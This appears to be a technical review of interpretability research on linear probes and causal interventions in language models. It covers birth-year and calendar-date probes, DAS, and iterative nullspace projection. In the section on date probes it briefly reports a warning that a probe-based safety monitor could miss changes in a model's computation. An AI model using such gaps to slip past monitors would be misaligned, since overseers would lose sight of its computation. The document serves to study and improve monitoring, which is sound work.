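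The second network is Llama-2-7B, which completed prompts such as "Nina Foch was born in 19" for 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The next digit is the decade, and Emneby and colleagues averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probes predicted the true birth year, rescaled to a variance of 1, from the 4,096 components of the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name.

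Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already shown that pushing Llama 2 activations along certain directions changes the years the models give. In one example, a push changed the answer for Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, and stronger pushes changed it to 1957 and 1968. Because such directions exist, if pushing along a probe's direction changes nothing, that is evidence that the probe missed a usable direction.

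### Learning a direction from its effects

To test a direction v on Llama, Emneby and colleagues ran interchanges between pairs of people. For example, they took the activation for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its coordinate along v with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the second person's true decade.

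For the Markov network, they picked a new belief and shifted the activation by the shortest vector that makes the probe read out that belief. The intervention loss measures how far the network's probabilities for the next letter are from the correct ones for the new belief.

They also needed a direction that did not come from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Arora and colleagues applied to grammar, comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They illustrate it with a toy network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It computes

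h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

If h₁ stood for the first input, copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the copied value is 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, which add up to only 1.54. The interchange works along v = (0.94, 0.34), because v·h equals x₁ exactly. It changes the activation to (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88.

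DAS starts from a random direction and uses gradient descent to find one whose interchanges give the right outputs. Emneby and colleagues trained one direction on Llama and two on the Markov network, where two numbers determine the belief because its three probabilities add up to 1.

### The weight on a direction that barely varies

The principal directions of a set of activations are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. A least-squares probe can therefore choose its weight on each one separately. Let z be the coordinate along one principal direction and y the property, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on squared weights, minimises

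Σ (wz − y)² + λw².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Σ z(wz − y) + λw = 0, so w = Σzy / (Σz² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Plain least squares is the case λ = 0, where a direction's weight is its covariance with the property divided by its variance. If two directions have the same small covariance but one has a hundredth of the variance, the one with less variance gets a hundred times the weight. In the example below, one direction is strongly related to the property and two are weakly related to it.

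| Variance | Covariance with property | Weight, λ = 0 | Share of squared weight, λ = 0 | Share of readout's variance, λ = 0 | Weight, λ/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 6% | 96% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 1% | under 1% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 94% | 4% | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the probe's weight vector points mostly along the direction with a variance of 0.01, although that direction accounts for only 4% of the readout's variance. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, more than 99% of the squared weight is on the strongly related direction.

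The small covariances can arise by chance. In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the property typically has a covariance with it of about σ_z σ_y/√n, where σ_z and σ_y are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the property. This chance covariance shrinks in proportion to σ_z, so a hundredfold drop in the coordinate's variance raises the weight only tenfold. The covariance can also be real but come from information that the network does not use, in which case more data will not remove it.

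### Accurate probes that change nothing

The table gives results for least squares, the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss, and DAS. Probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the property. For DAS, it comes from a linear readout fitted to the learned coordinates.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
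| Markov | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Markov | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama, the least-squares direction had an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. An interchange along a probe's own direction transfers the whole readout, so the probe's prediction changed completely while the model's answer stayed the same.

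The ridge probe's weights were fitted only to birth years, yet its direction came within 26.3° of the DAS direction, which is far closer than chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The top principal direction on Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction, so ridge does not simply favour directions that vary a lot.

These tests shift the activation only as far as real inputs do. On Llama, the standard deviation is about 0.14 along the least-squares direction and 2.0 along the ridge direction, so an interchange along the least-squares direction typically moves the activation about a thirteenth as far. On the Markov network, the difference is about 20,000-fold. The results show that natural variation along the least-squares directions has no effect, but a much larger shift might have one.

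### When held-out accuracy reveals the problem

Testing the probes on new data would have shown that the least-squares probe was the bad one on Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the people, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. On the Markov network, the same test would have led a researcher to choose the wrong probe. The least-squares probe had a lower loss than the ridge probe on held-out sequences (0.0004 against 0.0049), but the least-squares direction still had no effect.

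Overfitting can explain the Llama figures. A least-squares probe with d weights and n examples has an expected loss of about σ²(1 − d/n) on its training data and σ²/(1 − d/n) on new data, where σ² is the loss of the best possible linear probe. The probe fitted to all 8,000 people has a training loss of 0.067, which implies that σ² is about 0.14. For a probe fitted to 6,400 people, the formulas predict a loss of 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on new data, which match the observed values. With far more people, the least-squares probe should approach a loss of 0.14 and beat this ridge probe. It is unknown whether its direction would then affect the model's answers.

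The small covariances in the Markov network need another explanation, because Emneby and colleagues fitted the main probes to every possible sequence. They don't offer one, but their choice of layer suggests one. They read the activation at the network's final normalisation, which is followed by little more than a linear map that gives each letter a score. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the output depends on essentially two of the 64 dimensions. Most directions at this layer therefore have no effect on the output, whatever information they hold.

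The scores are also logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, whereas the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves, so a linear probe confined to those two dimensions can't reproduce the beliefs exactly. This would explain why both ridge and DAS recover a visibly distorted triangle. The least-squares probe can probably straighten it by adding small corrections from the other dimensions.

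Those corrections account for most of the weight vector. One principal direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The normalisation may have created this direction, since subtracting the average of an activation's components leaves one direction constant apart from rounding error. DAS searched combinations of the seven principal directions that hold 99.9% of the squared weight and found no direction with an effect. On Llama, it searched combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted principal directions, which hold 35% of the squared weight, and also found none.

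But a direction with a large weight can still contribute little to the readout. The ridge probe makes almost no use of the directions that barely vary, and its error is at most about 3% of the variance in the beliefs. Those directions can therefore supply only about 3% of the variance in the least-squares readout. The rest comes from directions that the ridge probe also uses. The least-squares probe on the Markov network measures beliefs well, even though its weight vector is useless for changing them.

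### How much control the directions give

On the Markov network, ridge and DAS cut the intervention loss by a factor of about 100. On Llama they only halved it, which is weak evidence that they replaced the first person's decade with the second's in each interchange. Suppose the two people's decades vary independently with variance V, and the model gives the first person's decade correctly before the intervention. Leaving its answer unchanged gives a loss of about 2V, while always answering with the average decade gives V. An intervention that merely erased the first person's decade would therefore also halve the loss, as would one that moved every answer 30% of the way to the second person's decade. An experimenter could distinguish these two cases by keeping the first person fixed and checking whether the answer rises with the second person's decade.

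Heinzerling and Inui's graded changes in birth years suggest that some of the control is real. They also found that this control is not very specific in Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the strength of a push and the number the model gave averaged 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for other properties, such as a town's population. They suggest that the smaller model may use one set of directions for small and large numbers in general. A test scored only on birth decades can't distinguish such a direction from one specific to birth years.

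DAS is also an imperfect reference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it can find a direction that the network does not normally use. Suppose the first component of an activation varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while the second can affect the output but is the same for every input. One input gives (0, 0) and another gives (1, 0). An interchange along v = (1, 1)/√2 turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The output may now change because the second component has a value that no real input produces.

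Emneby and colleagues tried to limit this risk by copying only values that real prompts produce, but this does not rule it out, because the coordinate along v in this example is also copied from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS and other common interventions often produce activations outside the normal range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely in the main activations passed between layers, where the Llama experiment took place. The agreement between ridge and DAS is also reassuring, since the ridge weights were not trained to change the output.

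However, the model's output did influence the choice of λ. Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen ridge probes and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, measured without a held-out set. As λ increased, the probe loss rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose. They did not report results for the λ with the best held-out accuracy, which a researcher without intervention data would normally choose.

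### Probes for yes-or-no properties

The formula for the weights applies to regression probes, which predict numbers, but most probes used in practice are classifiers. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern for truthfulness and sentiment with their own family of directions, which also uses a penalty λ. Held-out detection was best when λ was about equal to the average variance within each class, while steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger. Their results suggest that choosing λ by held-out accuracy would make it too small for steering.

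Weight vectors also vary more from sample to sample than differences of class means do. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their logistic probes five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for differences of class means. One would expect this if part of each weight vector depends on chance covariances.

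Another remedy is to keep the probe away from directions that have little effect on the model's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated which small changes to an activation would most alter a model's next-word probabilities. They averaged the results over many texts, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained linear probes that could use only those. Across 50 concepts, the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama-3.1-8B to 118% for Gemma-2-9B. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

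The restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference of class means, which is much easier to compute. Shafran and Geva also found that the best direction for promoting a concept depends on the text, so any single direction, however well fitted, is a compromise between texts. In most of the four models they tested, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2.

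### How much of an activation a property occupies

A probe can also succeed because the activations contain so many functions of the input that some weighted sum will match almost anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose checking for this by reversing the regression and predicting the activation from the properties. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's total variance that the properties explain linearly.

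They first tried this on small networks with 1,024 output components, whose inputs were fixed, random functions of two numbers. Linear probes recovered the two numbers with an R² of 1.000 in every case. The reverse R² was about 0.2 in an untrained network, 0.78 in one trained to report the numbers, and 0.99 in one trained with a penalty on its weights. The penalty also applied to the final readout, so it discouraged storing the numbers in directions that vary little, which take larger weights to read. Ridge regression penalizes a probe's weights in the same way, but the probe can only use directions that the network already has.

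To test pretrained networks, Kutluozen and colleagues made cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals and probed for the 12 numbers that give their positions. In the image model DINOv3-B/16, a probe with a fixed penalty λ reached an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. Part of this gap came from the fitting method, because the untrained copy's activations vary much less and the same λ therefore shrinks its probe's weights more. When they chose λ separately for each network, the pretrained model scored 0.91 and the untrained copy 0.66.

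The reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. These values have a ceiling below 1, because 12 numbers can explain no more variance than the top 12 principal directions do. In one of the two visual styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy 5%. On face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings. Larger versions of DINOv3 gave more accurate probes but a lower reverse R², so the positions became easier to read but explained less of the variance in the activation.

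Kutluozen and colleagues also drew the scenes in a second style, which is a large nuisance edit. They fitted probes in one style and applied them in the other, after subtracting each style's average activation. The readouts still correlated with the true positions, at 0.38 for one transfer and 0.53 for the reverse. But their R² fell as low as −58.8, meaning that the squared errors were about 60 times as large as those from always predicting the average. Rescaling the readouts using examples in the new style raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31. The probes therefore preserved some of the ordering of positions, but their readouts shifted when only the style changed.

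A high reverse R² can be misleading too. On simple pictures of single shapes, an untrained DINOv3 network scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09, although probes on the pretrained network were more accurate. The untrained network's activations varied along only a few directions, and factors such as the shape's position and size accounted for much of that variation.

A network can use a property even when this value is low. In the birth-year experiment, the variance along the DAS direction was 8.3, less than 0.04% of the total variance of Llama's activations, yet interchanges along it changed the model's answers. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from networks with low scores to work for steering on familiar inputs but become less reliable on unfamiliar ones. They have not yet tested this.

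## Calendar dates: a readable direction that can be deleted at no cost

The least-squares probe for birth years was accurate but pointed along a direction that Llama did not use. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a similar result in a task that requires arithmetic. They asked language models how many days lie between two dates and fitted a probe that reads dates from the activations with very little error. Deleting the directions that the probe reads hardly changed Gemma 2 2B's accuracy, but deleting four other directions at the same layer reduced it to zero.

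Input edits alone could not have shown this. The answer for 5 March to 10 June is 97 days. Changing June to July raises the answer to 127 and moves a readout of the second date forward by 30 days, so the readout and the answer change together. If both dates move forward by a month, the readout still moves by 30 days, but the answer changes by only one, to 96.

### A probe for the day of the year

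The probe has two linear readouts, which predict sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365) for day d of the year. These values place each date on a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January. For example, 10 June is day 161, at an angle of 159°, so its targets are 0.36 and −0.93. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the weights by ridge regression to activations from 3,650 prompts, with ten phrasings for each day of the year.

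The researchers performed both deletions at layer 1 of Gemma's 26 layers, where the probe had an R² of 0.981 on held-out prompts. The R² of 0.996 in the paper's introduction comes from layer 20. The researchers say they chose layer 1 because the probe was most accurate there, but they report slightly higher figures at layers 3 and 20. The layers that contribute most directly to the answer come much later, and a gradient-based estimate of this contribution peaks at layer 24.

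An R² of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. A month covers about 30° of the circle, so a readout that knew only the month could give the average target for that month and be wrong by at most about 15°. Its R² would be

(sin 15° / 0.262)² = 0.977,

where 0.262 is 15° in radians. A probe can therefore score above 0.97 by recognising twelve words.

The date probe reached an R² of 0.956 at layer 21 of an untrained Pythia 1.4B. This is probably because random weights still turn different words into different activations, which lets a linear readout tell March from June. Training raised the best R² only to 0.998, while a measure of how closely the dates formed a circle rose from 0.002 to 0.063. The probe's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that a network has learned anything about the calendar.

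### Deleting two subspaces

Removing the probe's directions from Gemma's activations made both readouts constant and lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 38.9%, or two fewer correct answers out of 332 questions. Fadnavis and colleagues then used a variant of DAS, the search method from the birth-year experiment, to find a four-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy on 100 held-out questions from 42% to 0%, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average.

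The optimised subspaces had similar effects in three other models.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Optimised subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

For the two larger models, the paper reports neither the effect of removing the probe's directions nor their angle to the optimised subspace. It does report the full comparison for two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B, with a probe R² of 1.0 on both. On 25 single-digit sums, removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy, while removing an optimised subspace cut it from 100% to 32%. On 60 questions about positions on a number line, removing the probe's directions raised accuracy by 6 points, while removing an optimised subspace cut it from 20% to 0%.

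The result may depend on which tokens the experimenters altered. According to the appendix, the deletion was applied at the position before the answer, but the pseudocode doesn't specify a position. If they altered only that token, both dates remained intact at their own tokens, where later layers could still read them. By layer 1, the final token has had little chance to collect information about the dates, so deleting a date direction there could be harmless even if the model used the same direction at the date tokens.

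The deletion was also small, since the probe's directions held less than 0.2% of the activation's squared length at every token of the duration questions. A new probe might still read the date from what remained. The experiments on parity and bracket depth address this objection directly. Fadnavis and colleagues partly address it with two methods designed to erase what linear probes can read, neither of which changed accuracy by more than 1 point.

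### Why random subspaces are about 88° apart

The paper summarises the split with the readout–mediator angle, the average of the principal angles between the readout subspace and the mediator. The mediator is the subspace that the researchers treat as producing the answer, here the one found by optimisation. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the rows of matrices P and M are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of PMᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles.

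In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The squared components of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The part of the vector inside a fixed k-dimensional subspace therefore has an average squared length of k/d, which gives a typical angle of

arccos √(k/d).

Gemma's activations have 2,304 components. For k = 4, the cosine is 0.042 and the angle is 87.6°. Simulated pairs of random four-dimensional subspaces were 87.9° apart on average, which is also the measured angle between the probe and the mediator.

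The measured angle is robust. Resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval of 87.3° to 88.3°, and the angle stayed close to the random value when Fadnavis and colleagues held out some phrasings, used nonlinear probes, or trained probes to predict the month or season instead. They warn that a safety monitor built on such a probe could miss a change in the model's computation, and they illustrate this with changes they constructed to stored activations.

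But a large angle is normal even between closely related directions. In the earlier two-component example, a readout tracked its feature perfectly at an angle of 84°. Date probes from different layers of Gemma are also nearly perpendicular, although they all read the same property. Their median squared cosine with the layer 1 probe was 0.003, which corresponds to an angle of about 87°.

The paper links the angle to the effect of a deletion with a theorem. Suppose the output depends only on the activation's coordinates in the mediator subspace, and changes by at most L times the change in those coordinates. Suppose also that activations have the same variance, σ², in every direction. Deleting another subspace then changes the output by a mean square of at most

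L²σ² Σ cos²θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are its principal angles to the mediator. Near 88° this limit is very small.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In Gemma's layer 1, most of the variance between dates lies in about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions. Deleting a direction with large variance can change what the model reads, even if that direction has a small cosine with the one the model reads along. Suppose activations vary only along u, with a standard deviation of 20, and the model reads them along m, which is at 87° to u (a cosine of 0.05). The coordinate along m then has a standard deviation of 20 × 0.05 = 1, and deleting u removes all of that variation.

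In the paper's own comparisons, deleting the four directions of greatest variance lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, although they lie about 87° from the mediator. Mean projection, which removes directions joining the average activations of different classes, lowered accuracy by the same amount at a similar angle. The directions it removes resemble what brain imaging researchers call patterns, while the probe's weights are a filter. The angle therefore doesn't distinguish a deletion that leaves accuracy unchanged from one that eliminates almost half of the model's correct answers.

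Fadnavis and colleagues rescaled the activations to check whether unequal variance explained the angle, and the overlap remained close to the random value. However, they describe multiplying every subspace by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is correct for activations, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by Σ^(1/2) to keep the same readout.

Intervening on both directions is a better test of whether they work separately. For example, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studied two directions with a cosine of 0.146, pushing activations along one while removing the other. The push kept its effect in three of four tests.

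### What the optimisation searched for

Fadnavis and colleagues use a version of DAS that sets the activation's coordinates in a subspace to zero, whereas DAS in the birth-year experiment swaps values between inputs. They adjust the subspace according to the model's loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the training goal. The pseudocode minimises the loss, which would find a harmless subspace, while the list of symbols describes a subspace trained to maximise it. This loss can't be negative, yet the reported final values for four dimensions are between −102 and −108, so the training must have minimised the negative of the loss. It therefore searched for the deletion that made the correct answer as improbable as possible.

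Any kind of damage to the model serves this goal, and the damage went well beyond losing the dates. A model that had lost the dates and guessed evenly among 365 numbers would have a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, but deleting the subspace raised the loss by about 69. Afterward, none of the model's answers could be read as an integer.

A deletion that targeted the calculation itself raised the loss much less. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them link dates about 30 or 61 days apart. Removing the ten strongest of these heads raised the loss by 0.49 and lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Deleting the optimised subspace raised the loss more than a hundred times as much, which should not have happened if the subspace mattered only because it provided input to these heads.

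The subspace may be partly tied to the wording of the question. The autoencoder features most aligned with it respond to "is" and other forms of "to be", and the subspace accounts for 11.3% of the activation's squared length at the final "is", compared with 5.0% at "January". But it probably also contains some calendar information, because the word vectors most aligned with it are those of month names. On 200 questions in the original phrasing, deleting the subspace reduced accuracy from 36% to 0%. On questions that compared dates explicitly, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%.

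But when Fadnavis and colleagues deleted the same subspace while the model answered questions unrelated to dates, they found that the subspace is not a general weak point.

| Control questions | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Next number in a sequence | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| What remains after removing items | 80 | 37.5% | 27.5% |

In a separate test, the most probable next word stayed the same for all 20 trivia questions and for 17 of 20 ordinary sentences, although the probabilities shifted about ten times as much as they did after random deletions. The researchers suggest that the third group did worse because it also involves subtraction.

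The size of the deletion does not explain the collapse either. The optimised subspace holds 19% of the activation's length, compared with 3% for the probe's directions and 4% for a random subspace, so the random controls removed much less. But deleting 50 autoencoder features removed 58% of the length and caused a drop of only 11.5 points.

Repeated searches for four directions in Gemma gave similar subspaces, 12° to 34° apart, which suggests that the optimisation found something stable. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, however, searches for eight and twelve directions found subspaces that overlapped only partly, yet deleting them still lowered performance by 33 and 35 points. There may be several subspaces whose deletion disrupts the task, and finding one does not establish that the model normally computes durations in it.

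In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined why swapping a trained direction can have more effect than swapping the whole activation, as it did with DAS in the grammar experiments. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B and film reviews, they trained a direction just before the output to have a large effect. Swapping it moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation. Earlier in the network, some learned directions had an effect even where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole input instead of exceeding it.

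An experimenter could also test the dates by replacing the entire layer 1 activation at the altered token with its value from a question about other dates. If the answer did not change to match the new dates, it would be very unlikely that the four directions at that token normally carry the date information.

### Two other experiments on dates

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used swaps that should change the model's answer to a specific new one, which general damage is unlikely to do. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". A circular probe could read the month at its own token throughout the network. At the last token, the probe could reliably read the circle only at layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the month and the number at layer 18.

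At layer 18, the model appears to add the month's number and the number of months as ordinary numbers. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, which is month 14 minus 12. Copying it from "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14 or 114. Across such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This is stronger evidence that a model doesn't necessarily calculate with the circle that a probe can read.

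Other probe directions in the experiment do affect the answer. Feucht and colleagues trained sine and cosine probes on ordinary addition, without any questions about months, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Pushing activations along these probes' weights moved answers about months towards the predicted ones, although the push had to be ten times the natural size.

In another task, disrupting a readable date subspace did reduce accuracy. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Shape Happens* (2025), gave models people's birth dates, asked questions such as who was born in summer, and looked for subspaces in which the dates formed a recognisable shape, such as a circle or a line. In their main example, adding noise within the identified subspace cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise in random subspaces changed it by about half a point. Adding noise is not equivalent to deleting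 a direction, because noise can move an activation further than deleting a direction along which activations barely vary. The tasks also differ, because a season can be determined from one birth date, whereas a duration requires combining two dates.

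## Parity and bracket depth: why deleting one direction does not remove the information

Deleting the date probe's directions hardly changed Gemma's accuracy. This shows that the model does not use the date only if the deletion removed the date from the layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this assumption on simpler tasks by fitting a second probe after the deletion. In almost every case, the second probe read the property as accurately as the first.

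### Three tasks with a running state

Jiang's networks read a string of symbols and, after each symbol, output a label that depends on all the symbols so far. In the parity task, the label is 1 if the string so far contains an odd number of 1s. In the permutation task, each symbol swaps or rotates three objects, and the label is their current order. In the bracket task, the label is the number of brackets still open, up to ten.

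| Task | Input | Label after each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Permutation, starting from ABC | swap the first two, move the first to the end | BAC, ACB |
| Bracket depth | ( [ ] ( | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

In these tasks, it is easy to work out how an input edit changes the label. Changing a 0 to a 1 reverses the parity at every later position, while swapping a neighbouring 0 and 1 leaves the parity after the pair unchanged. The test strings are random and contain many such variations, so a probe that is right at nearly every position must track the label closely. It remains unclear whether the network uses the direction the probe reads.

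Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a readout of depth can succeed by counting, without necessarily reflecting which brackets are open. Jiang trained some networks to output the type of the innermost open bracket and others to output the depth, then probed both for the type in cases where counting could not help. At layer 2 of the transformers (numbered from 0), probe accuracy was 0.96 in those trained on type and 0.54 in those trained on depth, where guessing would give 0.50.

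### Fitting a second probe

The main experiments used five kinds of small network, which were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state as it reads) and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had four layers and 128 components per activation. Jiang fitted a logistic probe at one layer, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and fitted a new probe to the altered activations at the same layer. For bracket depth at layer 0 of the transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity at layer 3 of Mamba, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

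There were 60 training runs, four for each combination of network and task. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on parity, and only one of them changed substantially.

A probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, and the differences between these vectors span one fewer direction than there are classes. The eleven possible bracket depths therefore give ten directions. Jiang reports that new probes also recovered after all ten were deleted.

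Deleting one direction can leave the information in place if the network also stores it in another. For example, suppose y is 1 or −1 and the network stores it as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe's readout is now constant, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The effect on the network's answer depends on which coordinates its later layers use. Jiang describes the first two cases in the table, and the third is another possibility.

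| Later layers read | Network's answer after the deletion | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | At chance | Perfect |
| The second coordinate | Still correct | Perfect |
| The sum of both | Still correct | Perfect |

Jiang concludes that the size of an accuracy drop cannot establish whether the network needed y. This is right about the information, but a large drop can still be good evidence that the network uses the deleted direction. If deleting the first coordinate ruins the answer and comparable deletions do not, the network uses that coordinate, even though a copy of y survives elsewhere. Canby and colleagues make a similar point about earlier criticisms of deletion methods, arguing that the question is whether a model already uses a property, not whether it could be retrained to do so. A refitted probe is newly trained, whereas the network's later layers keep their old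 weights and may be unable to read the surviving copy.

A small drop is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the deleted direction or may be able to get the same information from another one. An interchange can distinguish these cases. Replacing the first coordinate with −y has no effect on a network that reads only the second coordinate. If the network reads the sum of the two, the replacement makes that sum zero, which favors neither answer.

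### Why the probe's weights are a poor choice for deletion

In this example, deleting one direction could have removed y completely. The difference of class means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) for every input.

The same is true of any yes-or-no property. If a share p of the inputs have the property, the covariance between the activation and the label is

Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

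where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. Deleting the direction μ₁ − μ₀ makes the averages equal, so the covariance becomes zero. A least-squares probe fitted to the altered activations then does best with weights of zero, which give a constant readout. The same holds for logistic regression.

The probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the mean difference because they also cancel noise. If the angle between the two is θ, deleting the wethe weights' direction leaves sin θ of the mean difference's length. At 73°, a typical angle for the probes in Llama 3.1 8B, 96% of the length remains. This may explain much of the recovery, although the new probe is also affected by any noise the old one was cancelling.

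Scaling can make the problem worse. Jiang's probes use components divided by their standard deviations, so converting the weights back to the original scale enlarges the weights on components that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba on parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but the deletion removed little variance, as with the least-squares direction for birth years. Jiang therefore recommends disregarding single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times as much variance as a random one.

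### Deleting directions until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues used to find eight directions for relative clauses, repeats the deletion. The experimenter fits a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, and fits another classifier to what is left. In symbols, if ŵᵢ is the unit weight vector of the classifier in round i,

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ − (ŵᵢ·hᵢ)ŵᵢ.

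The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than chance. Then, while the network runs, the experimenter deletes all the collected directions at once and measures the change in the network's output.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test of whether a model uses a property. The researchers erased six linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 components, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, BERT was right 94% of the time, partly because the word was visible in the input.

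| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after | After as many random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
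| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the damage from deletion had almost no correlation with the probe's accuracy. Ranking the properties by damage gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted, so random deletions are an important comparison. Deleting grammatical relations removed most of the activation, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage, so the evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than the evidence that it uses parts of speech.

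Elazar and colleagues also checked whether losing the erased property explained the damage. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra components and retrained its output layer. This brought accuracy to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

In the phrase-boundary tests, BERT predicted hidden words with about 58% accuracy. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions instead lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. The model may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from context.

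### What erasure cost Jiang's networks

Jiang applied the same procedure to the small networks, removing up to 100 directions, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

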